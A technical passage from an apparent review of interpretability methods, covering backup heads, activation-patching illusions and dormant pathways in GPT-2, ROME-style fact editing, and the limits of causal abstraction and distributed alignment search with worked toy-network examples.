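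These edits separate direct from indirect effects, but a direct effect is not a better measure of importance in general. Heads that detect the repeated name work by influencing later heads, so freezing those later heads would hide what the detecting heads do. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers in the Chinchilla model had large total effects but almost no direct effect on the answer. Freezing also puts the network in a state it would not reach by itself, since the outputs of later components stay as they were before the head was ablated. As Mueller notes, the number of paths between two components grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so researchers need a hypothesis about which paths to test.

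### Interaction and Shapley measures

The interaction between two ablations is the damage from doing both minus the sum of the damage from doing each alone. If losing the correct answer counts as 1 unit of damage, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 in the OR case and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 in the AND case. With more components, there are also interactions among three, four or more. Measuring all of them for the 26 heads in the IOI circuit would require testing about 67 million combinations of ablations.

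A Shapley value, a measure from game theory, instead gives each component one score: the damage from removing it, averaged over every possible order of removing all the components. In the OR case, removing A first does no damage and removing it second does all the damage, so A scores ½, and so does B. The scores identify both heads, which single ablations miss. But the heads also score ½ each in the AND case, where the first removal does all the damage. Shapley values show that both components matter, but not whether they are alternatives or depend on each other. Calculating them exactly also requires testing every subset of components, so in a large network researchers have to estimate them from a sample.

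As a compromise, Gong and colleagues measure how much a candidate's effect changes when $S$ is removed. This change equals the sum of all the candidate's interactions with members of $S$. Finding it takes only two measurements, but they do not show which members of $S$ the candidate backs up.

### Is a backup part of the normal mechanism?

A head that does nothing on an ordinary IOI sentence is not part of how the model answers that sentence. Self-repair may be an accident of the experiment, since the model was not trained with heads ablated. Rushing and Nanda say they first assumed that models repaired themselves "intentionally", but became more cautious after seeing how much normalisation could explain.

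An explanation is often meant to predict what happens under intervention. Wang and colleagues called a circuit complete if it responds to ablations as the full model does, and by that standard the backup heads belong in the circuit. Gong and colleagues removed the three main name-copying heads from both the circuit and the full model and measured the gap between their responses. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.24 after they added the eight heads their method had chosen. A small gap does not show that a method has found the right heads, though. Another method reduced the gap to 0.18, but removing the heads it chose affected the output quite differently from removing the documented backups.

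The word "backup" also covers heads that behave differently from one another. Four of the eight documented backups behave much like the main name-copying heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that for three of these four, corrupting the head had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were present, so these three seem to be ordinary contributors, at least on this measure. Another documented backup fits the name better, since its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the main heads were gone. Yet another changed from hurting performance to helping it.

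A head that is inactive on one task may be active on others. Rushing and Nanda report that the IOI backups also copy names in more general text, without any ablation. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the main heads normally read, the backups began copying names on the IOI task too. Perhaps several heads can respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and the first to act usually cancels it. If so, the backups are part of the model's normal mechanism for copying names, even though they are inactive in most IOI sentences. However, Rushing and Nanda saw no sign of self-repair for heads that perform more basic operations, such as attending to the previous token.

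## Edits that work through a pathway the network does not normally use

A backup head can hide the effect of editing a component that the network uses. Conversely, a learned edit can change the output just as a hypothesis predicts, but through a component that the network does not normally use to produce its answer.

### A network with three units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen with a small network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

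$$h = x\,(1,\,0,\,1), \qquad y = (0,\,2,\,1)\cdot h = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The third unit receives $x$ and passes it on. The first unit also receives $x$, but it is disconnected because its outgoing weight is zero, so changing it cannot affect the output. The second unit is dormant, meaning that it is 0 for every input, but changing it would affect the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. A researcher patches each unit in turn, then patches along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, the sum of the disconnected and dormant units' directions, scaled to length 1.

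| Edit | $h$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None, base input | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| None, source input | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Patch the first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Patch the second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Patch the third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Patch along $v$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The activation's value along $v$ is $1/\sqrt2$ on the base input and $5/\sqrt2$ on the source input. The patch therefore adds $(4/\sqrt2)\,v = (2, 2, 0)$ to the base activation. The second unit is now 2, which adds 4 to the output.

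The output is the same as it would be after patching the third unit, yet the third unit still holds the base value. The patch reads the difference between the inputs from a unit that does not affect the output, and writes it into a unit that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues would call this a pernicious divergence. Patching the first two units together gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so patching a direction within the pair has an effect that patching the whole pair does not.

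### The general condition

The same thing can happen in the hidden layer of a transformer's MLP. The rest of the network sees that layer's activation $h$ only after multiplication by a matrix $W$. Let $\Delta = h(x_s) - h(x_b)$ be the difference between the source and base activations. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 then changes the layer's output by

$$(v\cdot\Delta)\,Wv.$$

For this to change the answer, the prompts must differ along $v$, and $Wv$ must matter to later layers. A direction can get each property from a different part of itself. We can write $v = n + r$, where $n$ lies in the null space of $W$, so that $Wn = 0$, and $r$ lies in the row space, which contains all the directions at right angles to the null space. The change becomes

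$$(n\cdot\Delta)\,Wr + (r\cdot\Delta)\,Wr.$$

If $r$ is dormant, $r\cdot\Delta$ is close to zero and only the first term remains. The edit then takes the difference between the prompts from $n$, which cannot affect the output by itself, and changes the output through $r$, which normally barely varies.

Makelov and colleagues check for a dormant pathway by patching along the row-space part alone and comparing the result with the original patch. If the row-space part is dormant, most of the effect should disappear. They also compare how much natural activations vary along the row-space and nullspace parts.

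### Name position in GPT-2 small

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small (counting from 0) write a signal indicating whether the repeated name came first or second. The name-copying heads, in layer 9 onwards, read this signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

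Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn one direction in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names, so the correct answer, such as "Mary", was the same for both. A patch that changes only the position signal should still make the model ignore "Mary" and answer "John".

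They measured how much the logit difference between the two names fell, as a percentage of its original value. At 100% the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit on average. They also counted how many predictions flipped.

| Patch | Logit-difference decrease | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
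| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP direction behaves like $v$ in the small network. Patching along it has a substantial effect, but most of that effect disappears when the direction's null-space part is removed, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. The MLP normally writes little about name position into the residual stream, but it writes a strong signal after the patch along this direction.

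The residual-stream direction passes the same check, but the check is less exact there because every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component. Makelov and colleagues therefore replaced the row space with the 192 dimensions that the three main name-copying heads read. Better evidence came from the heads known to produce the position signal, which were the only components whose output along this direction depended on the order of the names. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which the name-copying heads' attention was most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

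A larger subspace did not remove the problem. With 100 dimensions in the MLP, the decrease was 62%, but it shrank to 17% when Makelov and colleagues split each dimension into its null-space and row-space parts and patched all the parts separately. In the residual stream, the same procedure left the effect almost unchanged.

### Why an unused MLP can contain such a direction

Makelov and colleagues expect these directions to be common wherever an MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP reads from the residual stream, so its hidden activations usually reflect the signal even if the MLP does nothing with it. In GPT-2 small, the matrix $W$ maps 3,072 hidden neurons to a 768-dimensional output, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for a disconnected direction that varies with the signal. $W$ can also produce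 any vector in the residual stream, so some direction in the hidden layer would write the signal if activated.

This argument does not depend on what the MLP has learned. To test it, they gave an MLP random weights, scaled so that its output had a normal length, and trained DAS on its hidden activations. They then added the change that the patch caused in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. The logit difference fell even more than with the original direction. This is the strongest evidence that the direction reflects the MLP's place in the network rather than a mechanism it learned.

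The evidence that such directions are widespread is less direct. Makelov and colleagues found them in only two tasks. Their measurements of GPT-2 small's MLP layers support the argument's two assumptions, that the output matrices can write any signal and that the hidden activations largely retain signals from the residual stream. The directions therefore probably exist elsewhere, but the measurements do not show that patching them would change the model's answer in other tasks.

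### Does the check reject good directions?

Researchers who had developed DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the null-space check to the small network's third unit, which both sides accept as a faithful place to patch.

The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the row space is the line through (0, 2, 1). The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a row-space part of (0, 0.4, 0.2) and a null-space part of (0, −0.4, 0.8). With inputs of 1 and 5, $\Delta = (4, 0, 4)$. The row-space part has a dot product of 0.8 with $\Delta$, so patching along it adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16) to the activation. The output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the check would reject the third unit's direction even though it carries the signal.

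Wu and colleagues conclude from this that nothing generally keeps a network's activations on real inputs out of the next layer's null space. A faithful direction may therefore lie partly in that null space, and a large component there is not a sign of error.

The lesson is right, but the calculation depends on the length of the row-space part, which is 0.45. Patching along a line normally uses a vector of length 1, and Makelov and colleagues describe the check this way. Using length 1 instead changes the result for both directions.

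| Direction | Full patch | Row-space part, length unchanged | Row-space part, scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Sum of the first two units | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The supposedly illusory direction does better than the faithful one when the row-space part keeps its original length, and both pass when it is scaled to length 1. By the arithmetic, scaling makes the loss smaller, contrary to a footnote in the reply. The check can't separate the two directions in this network because the output is a single number. The row space is therefore a line, and the row-space parts of any two directions differ only in length.

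The check can be informative for GPT-2's MLP, whose row space has 768 dimensions. If the two prompts' activations differed only along the learned direction, patching the row-space part would keep the whole effect if that part were scaled to length 1. Without scaling, it would keep a share equal to the square of the part's length. The length was about 0.75, so the share would be about 56%. The measured effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%, which is 29% of the original. The length of the row-space part therefore does not explain the drop if the logit difference responds roughly in proportion to the edit. Real activations differ along many directions, so even a faithful direction could fail the check, and failing it is evidence of a dormant pathway but not proof.

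### How much is 46.7%?

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP direction has a large enough effect to need explaining. It flipped only 4.2% of predictions, in a model that gets 91.6% of these sentences right. In their earlier study of Alpaca, DAS reached accuracies around 85% under new conditions. They interpret 4.2% as "a failure to find any relevant structure", which would mean that DAS correctly showed that the MLP does not carry the variable.

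A fall in logit difference can make a small change in the model's prediction look large. If the patch lowers the probability of one name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half.

This warning matters for uncertain predictions, but GPT-2 was usually confident here. The average logit difference was about 3.3, or odds of roughly 27 to 1 in favour of the correct name. A 46.7% fall in that difference would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a large change from editing one direction in one layer.

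Counting flipped predictions can also miss components that matter. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on each layer-8 attention head separately, every head scored 0%. Two of these heads are known to carry the position signal, and leaving either out of a joint patch reduced accuracy the most. Even together, these two scored below 20%. A score near zero for a single component is therefore weak evidence that it contributes nothing. The random-weight experiment suggests an explanation for the smaller logit-difference effect that doesn't involve the MLP's normal function.

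The two teams agree on where the signal is. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and obtained about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They traced most of the signal to layer 8's attention heads. A researcher who compared locations by accuracy would have chosen the residual stream and ignored the MLP.

### Illusion or fact?

Wu and colleagues object more broadly to the word "illusion". They accept that an MLP between two communicating components will often contain a direction of this kind. They see this as a fact about distributed representations that methods for studying networks should be able to discover.

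They point out that the small network can be described in more than one way. If we replace the first two units with their sum and their difference, each scaled to length 1, the three units contribute

$$y = x - x + x.$$

The sum contributes $x$, the difference contributes $-x$, and the third unit contributes $x$. Patching along the sum changes the first term from 1 to 5, so the output is 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In this description, the patch changed one of two contributions that normally cancel, rather than creating a new pathway.

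GPT-2's MLP might likewise contain two subspaces that both carry the position signal but have opposite effects. Patching the whole MLP would then change nothing, while patching one subspace would reveal its contribution. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot rule this out and that other studies have found whole attention heads that partly cancel each other. They consider it unlikely because near-perfect cancellation would have to be common and the effect appears even with random weights.

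The random weights are strong evidence against the idea that training created a pair of cancelling mechanisms in this MLP. The patched pathway is still real in the sense that the network responds to it, and Wu and colleagues are right that a full account of how the network responds to interventions would include it. But an account of how GPT-2 normally finds the right name does not need to include it, because the MLP writes almost none of the position signal unless someone patches it.

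### The labels depend on the coordinates

Makelov and colleagues also concede that the labels "faithful", "disconnected" and "dormant" in their small network depend on which coordinates we use. They rotate the hidden layer so that the patched direction $v$ becomes the first coordinate.

| New coordinate | Value on input $x$ | Weight to the output | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ | $0.71x$ | 1.41 | carries the signal |
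| $(-1, 1, -2)/\sqrt6$ | $-1.22x$ | 0 | disconnected |
| $(-1, 1, 1)/\sqrt3$ | 0 | 1.73 | dormant |

The direction that looked illusory now carries $x$ to the output by itself. The original third unit now mixes the disconnected and dormant coordinates. Patching that unit gives (1, 0, 5), whose value along the dormant coordinate is $4/\sqrt3$, while patching along $v$ gives (3, 2, 1) and leaves that coordinate at zero. The two edits have swapped roles, although the network computes the same function.

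Two different patches can therefore produce the same output in the small network, and deciding which one is right requires a reason to prefer one set of coordinates. For GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues base this preference on the boundaries between components. A rotation that made the MLP direction look faithful would have to mix the MLP's neurons with activations outside it, such as those in the residual stream. They argue against such mixing because attention heads and MLPs tend to do different kinds of work. This way of dividing up the network is reasonable and has a good deal of evidence behind it, but it is still an assumption, and the experiments depend on it.

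### Editing facts

Some of the same mathematics applies to edits of a network's weights. ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes what a language model recalls about a subject by adding a rank-one matrix to the matrix $W$ in an MLP layer:

$$W' = W + ab^{\mathsf T}, \qquad W'h = Wh + (b\cdot h)\,a.$$

The vector $b$ determines which activations trigger the edit, and the layer then adds $a$ to its output. To make a model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, ROME sets $b$ to respond to the Eiffel Tower and $a$ to lead to "Rome", while changing the layer's output for other inputs as little as possible.

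The success of such an edit does not show that the layer stored the original fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared edits with causal tracing, which corrupts a prompt and then restores activations to find where they bring the answer back. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing did not locate the fact, and the tracing results did not help identify the best MLP layer to edit. The paper also tested other goals, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. Tracing results were related to success for one of these goals, but the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

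The network with three units shows how an edit can succeed without finding anything stored. To make it output 5 when the input is 1, we can take $a = 4$ and $b = (1, 0, 0)$, which changes the output weights from (0, 2, 1) to (4, 2, 1). The first unit, which previously had no effect, now adds 4. The edit has created a pathway and left the original one in place. (In this network it also changes the answer for every other nonzero input, which ROME would try to avoid.)

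Makelov and colleagues prove that any patch along one direction in an MLP has a matching rank-one edit to the weights $W$. The patch changes the layer's output by $(v\cdot\Delta)\,Wv$. If $a$ is that vector and $b$ is any vector with $b\cdot h(x_b) = 1$, adding $ab^\top$ to $W$ produces exactly the same change on the base prompt. The weight edit also affects all other tokens, but in their experiments this made a negligible difference to the model's answers.

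They tested the patches on GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 40 pairs of facts. Patching along the learned directions often changed the model's answer to the other fact in the pair. Patching only the row-space part, or the whole MLP activation, had almost no such effect. In the conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), they report that the difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the null-space part and about 0.4 with the row-space part. The edit therefore mainly used information about the subject that the MLP's output matrix ignores.

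They also started from ROME's edits and replaced each one with an intervention along one direction. In layers 20 to 35, the replacements had effects similar to those of the original edits. Without the null-space part, the replacements failed almost completely, and the new answer gained less than 0.1% of the probability available to it.

Wu and colleagues object to the patching experiment on facts because it trained a new direction for each pair and tested it on the same pair. That direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and it may not work for any other fact. This is a serious problem if the aim is to find a general variable such as "the landmark's city", but less so for the comparison with ROME, which also makes a separate edit for each fact. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, was added as an author for the conference version, which acknowledges that the effect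 seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Overfitting is a less likely explanation for the IOI result because its test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

The dormant-pathway account plausibly explains what Hase and colleagues found and how edits could work in many layers. But the comparison mainly measured whether the requested answer became more likely, not whether the model also updated related facts, as it might if the edit had changed a stored fact. A new pathway may be acceptable to someone who only wants to change the answer, but the edit's success is not evidence of where the old answer came from.

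### Edits at randomly chosen heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this kind of inference on the broader behaviour of truthfully answering questions that people often get wrong. They used Alpaca, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier study had trained probes to find the heads that seemed to encode truthfulness best, then steered those heads.

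Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible rank-one changes to the weights at 16 heads chosen by probes and at 16 random heads. Editing the chosen heads worked about as well as training the output weights of all the heads, but editing the random heads often worked just as well. Earlier results with ordinary steering vectors had looked like good evidence that the chosen heads were special, because editing them worked much better than editing random heads, which often did nothing noticeable.

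The conclusion did not hold with fewer heads either. Of 24 randomly selected heads, five could each match the full training on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If five separate heads can each control the behaviour, finding a head that controls it does not show where the model represents truthfulness.

The heads chosen by probes had a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may differ from the random heads in some way that the main test did not detect. Wang and Veitch did not examine how the effect reached the output, so the experiment does not show that the random heads worked through dormant pathways. It supports the more general point that a sufficiently optimised edit can succeed in places that have no special connection with the behaviour.

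### Making such edits less likely

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream because, at a given token, signals from earlier components cannot bypass a patch there. With a patch to an MLP's hidden layer, those signals can still travel around it through the residual stream. They also recommend checking which components write to a learned direction and which read from it, as they did for the direction encoding name position.

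Another option is to choose the subspace without optimizing for its effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into subspaces that carry as little information about each other as possible, and only then patches them. This makes patching less likely to create unnatural combinations of values.

In the network with three units, the direction $v$ would fail this rule, because $x$ can be recovered from either $v$ or the rest of the activation. The third unit would also fail, because the first unit holds a copy of the same number. The direction (1, 0, 1), along which the activation varies, would pass. Patching along it turns (1, 0, 1) into (5, 0, 5), which is the activation for an input of 5. This patch avoids the dispute over coordinates, but it no longer shows which unit passes the signal on.

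Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing every learned patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. They prove that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, then to a first approximation the effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have an opposing effect. In GPT-2's MLP, patching the learned direction had an effect of 46.7% and patching the whole activation had an effect of −8%, so the rest of the activation would have to contribute roughly −55%. This opposing effect follows from the arithmetic and does not by itself show that the network contains two mechanisms that cancel.

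The training objective helps explain why DAS finds such directions. The usual objective rewards a patch for making the intended answer more likely, even when the patch's effect already exceeds that of patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the last residual-stream activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. For movie reviews in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a direction learned with the usual objective had three times that effect. Across fourteen models, training DAS to match the effect of changing the input removed most of the excess.

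Inside the networks, patches found with the usual objective also had larger effects than whole-activation patches at most of the places tested, including some where the whole-activation patch had no significant effect. By this measure, even the effect of the residual-stream direction for name position is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream, although the other evidence for that direction is good.

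Patching along a learned direction can have an effect of the right size and still use a dormant pathway. In the network with three units, patching along $v$ changes the output from 1 to 5, but so does patching the entire hidden layer, so comparing the two shows no excess. The excess appears only if the researcher compares patching along $v$ with patching the first two units together, which has no effect. The comparison therefore works best with the smallest component that contains the learned direction, and it depends on the same assumption about where one component ends and another begins.

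## How much freedom a structural hypothesis may have

The disputed edits in GPT-2 used rotations as their alignment maps, the functions that translate activations into the variables of an explanation. Rotations are fairly rigid, but a more flexible map can make almost any explanation appear to fit. A structure-aware edit is therefore informative only to the extent that its map is restricted.

### Causal abstraction

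Distributed alignment search (DAS) rests on a theory called causal abstraction. An explanation is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the explanation's variables has the same effect as intervening on the matching activations. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

Here $N$ is the network, $A$ is the explanation and $i$ is an edit to the network. The function $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the explanation's variables, and $\omega$ translates the edit. Editing the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the edit and running the explanation with it. The earlier patches of $x + y$ in a network that adds three numbers tested this condition.

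The strictest version of the theory gives each variable its own group of neurons. A looser version first recodes the activation with an invertible alignment map $\phi$, patches the coordinates assigned to the variable, and converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. This procedure patches neurons directly if $\phi$ is the identity, and it is ordinary DAS if $\phi$ is a rotation. The definition of causal abstraction does not require $\phi$ to be either.

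### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if $\phi$ may be any invertible function. They proved that every explanation that computes the right answers then fits the network perfectly, under five assumptions:

1. We could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can with texts and digital images.
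2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has room for the explanation's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network does the task correctly.

These conditions are mild for a language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in principle, but language models seem able to produce all their tokens in practice.

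The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. It gives each input a code in which every coordinate alone identifies the input. Patching one coordinate then mixes two codes into one that no input produces, so $\phi^{-1}$ can turn it into any spare activation, including one that yields whatever answer the explanation predicts.

Suppose a network reports whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both true, and encodes the $n$th of the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) as $(n, n)$. Under one explanation, the first coordinate stores $x_1$. Under another, it stores whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ match, and the network answers "true" if they match and $x_1$ is true. Both explanations give the same function, but they imply different results when the code is patched.

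| Source | Base | Patched code | Prediction if the variable is $x_1$ | Prediction if it is "the inputs match" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, 2) | true | false |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | false | true |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 2) | true | false |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 4) | false | false |

We can support the first explanation by choosing a $\phi^{-1}$ that maps (4, 2) to an activation for which the network outputs "true". We can support the rival explanation by choosing a $\phi^{-1}$ that maps (4, 2) to an activation for which the network outputs "false". Both maps reach 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on the same network, so we can't use IIA to determine which variable the network computes.

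### Fitting explanations to random networks

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training could find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could by using invertible neural networks as alignment maps.

The first experiments used the equality task, where rotations had located the two "this pair matches" variables in the first layer of a small network but not in later layers. Non-linear maps scored close to 100% in every layer, so the earlier difference between layers depended on the kind of map. On networks with random weights, the most complex maps still scored over 80%.

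Training did not find every map that the theorem guarantees. An explanation in which the network first stores a copy of the first object scored near 50%, about chance, with every kind of map. With the usual 1.28 million training examples, the non-linear map could not fit this explanation even to the training data, but with only 1,000 examples to memorise, it fitted more than 99% of them.

The second task was indirect object identification (IOI), with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed variable was whether the repeated name came first or second. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size. They also aligned the explanation, though less accurately, with the fully trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task.

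These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes the network can do the task. When the source and base differ, the map can supply the right answer itself, so the network's ability hardly matters.

The complexity of the map did matter during training. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task after about 3,000 steps. A map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout, even before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training, and linear maps came close only on the fully trained model.

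### What linear maps leave out

Allowing only linear maps would exclude some encodings that networks learn, though not the circle of weekdays, which lies in a plane. Geiger and colleagues cite an excluded encoding in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, where a vector's direction identifies a symbol and its magnitude identifies the symbol's position.

A single number is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a network stores two symbols, $a$ and $b$, each either 1 or −1, as

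$$h = 10a + b.$$

The four possible values are 11, 9, −9 and −11. To change $a$ from 1 to −1 while keeping $b = 1$, we have to turn 11 into −9. Patching from a source with the value −11 copies both symbols. No rotation can separate them because both are encoded along one line. A non-linear map can separate them, since the sign of $h$ gives $a$ and subtracting $10a$ from $h$ leaves $b$.

Linear maps can miss a variable that the network uses, while unrestricted maps can find one that it doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. It is uncertain how much linear maps miss in practice. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a large pretrained language model.

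### Linear maps can also invent variables

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that restricting the map to linear functions does not remove the risk. They consider the absurd hypothesis that, in English, masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are".

Suppose an activation has a coordinate $g$, which is −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine subjects, and a coordinate $n$, which is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The network writes "are" if $n$ is above 0, and ignores $g$ when choosing the verb. Now take the linear map

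$$z_1 = g, \qquad z_2 = n - g, \qquad\text{with inverse}\qquad g = z_1, \quad n = z_1 + z_2.$$

The activation for "the man" is $(g, n) = (-1, -1)$, which becomes $z = (-1, 0)$. For "the woman", $z_1$ is 1. Patching $z_1$ from "the woman" into "the man" gives $z = (1, 0)$, which converts back to $(g, n) = (1, 1)$. The network then outputs "are", as the absurd hypothesis predicts. Patching in the other direction gives $(g, n) = (-1, -3)$, and the network outputs "is".

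A parasite feature is a false variable of this kind. It reads from one direction and writes to an unrelated one, which the network can use all the time, unlike the dormant direction in GPT-2's MLP. In this example, the edited activation is identical to the natural activation for "the women", so a search for unnatural activations would find nothing wrong.

A rotation can't quite do this here, because it can raise $n$ by at most 1, from −1 to 0. If $g$ took the values −2 and 2 instead, a rotation by 45 degrees would raise $n$ to 1. *Parasite Features* also proves a version of its result for rotations, under stricter conditions.

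The experiments used a rotation followed by a general linear map on just two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this was enough to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama 3.1 8B, it appeared to find the carried 1 in two-digit addition, which ordinary DAS had failed to find.

Several further results suggest that the model does not use this supposed carry variable:

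- Ablating both of its dimensions reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after ablating random planes.
- Within the plane, sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but moving along the other diagonal was what changed the answer. In a genuine case, ordinary subject–verb agreement, the prompts already lay in the regions that produced their own answers.
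- The same information about carrying could also drive changes to the answer of sizes other than 10.

The ablation is the weakest of these, because other components might have compensated. The last result is the most persuasive, since a real carry changes the tens digit by exactly one. The model may still have a carry variable in some non-linear form.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even without rotations, several explanations can pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to search almost exhaustively.

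They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, or 45,543 in total.

Next they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold their variables. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. So even a perfect score on every possible patch was not enough to determine which algorithm the network used or which neurons held its variables.

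Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Language models are very large but also learn a great many tasks, so we can't tell from these trends how many explanations they have.

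The counts probably overstate the real disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But a network can compute a value in one layer and pass it to the next, in which case both placements are correct. Alignments with different algorithms are a more serious problem. Preferring the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate.

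Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique if the aim is only to predict or control a network.

### Does the theorem make causal abstraction trivial?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to an old problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if we may match physical states to computational states however we like, almost any object counts as running almost any program. Later definitions added causal requirements to prevent this. The theorem strengthens the argument because its maps meet those requirements too.

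One of their examples needs only a few logic gates. Suppose a circuit for the equality task stores whether the first pair matches, and also stores the final answer. No part of it stores whether the second pair matches, but the second pair matches exactly when the two stored values are equal. An invertible recoding therefore turns this circuit into one that checks the two pairs separately. To change "the first pair matches" in the recoded version, a researcher has to flip both of the original circuit's stored values to keep the second pair's value the same.

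Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that the original circuit implements the algorithm that checks the pairs separately, because the recoding gives a researcher full control over the algorithm's variables. But they distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. A good explanation should also predict what the system does in untested cases, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that.

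They cite a follow-up to the price-bracket experiments on Alpaca as evidence that explanations can meet this standard. Finding the variables with linear maps helped predict how a model would respond to variants of the task, such as prices in Turkish lira.

This is a good reply, but if even an unrestricted map can establish implementation, then a high IIA on its own shows that a researcher can control the network and reveals little about how the network works. The case for a mechanism has to come from further tests.

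### Testing on new inputs

A lookup table should fail on inputs it has not seen. The main IOI experiment tested maps on new sentences that reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored 100% and linear maps scored reasonably high. This is the best evidence that a flexible map can be informative, although it comes from one model and one task.

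Testing on new inputs is less useful against parasite features. The maps in *Parasite Features* worked on test prompts outside the training data, because a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects also separates new subjects. A researcher needs new cases where the proposed mechanism and a parasite feature would lead to different answers.

### Controls on untrained networks

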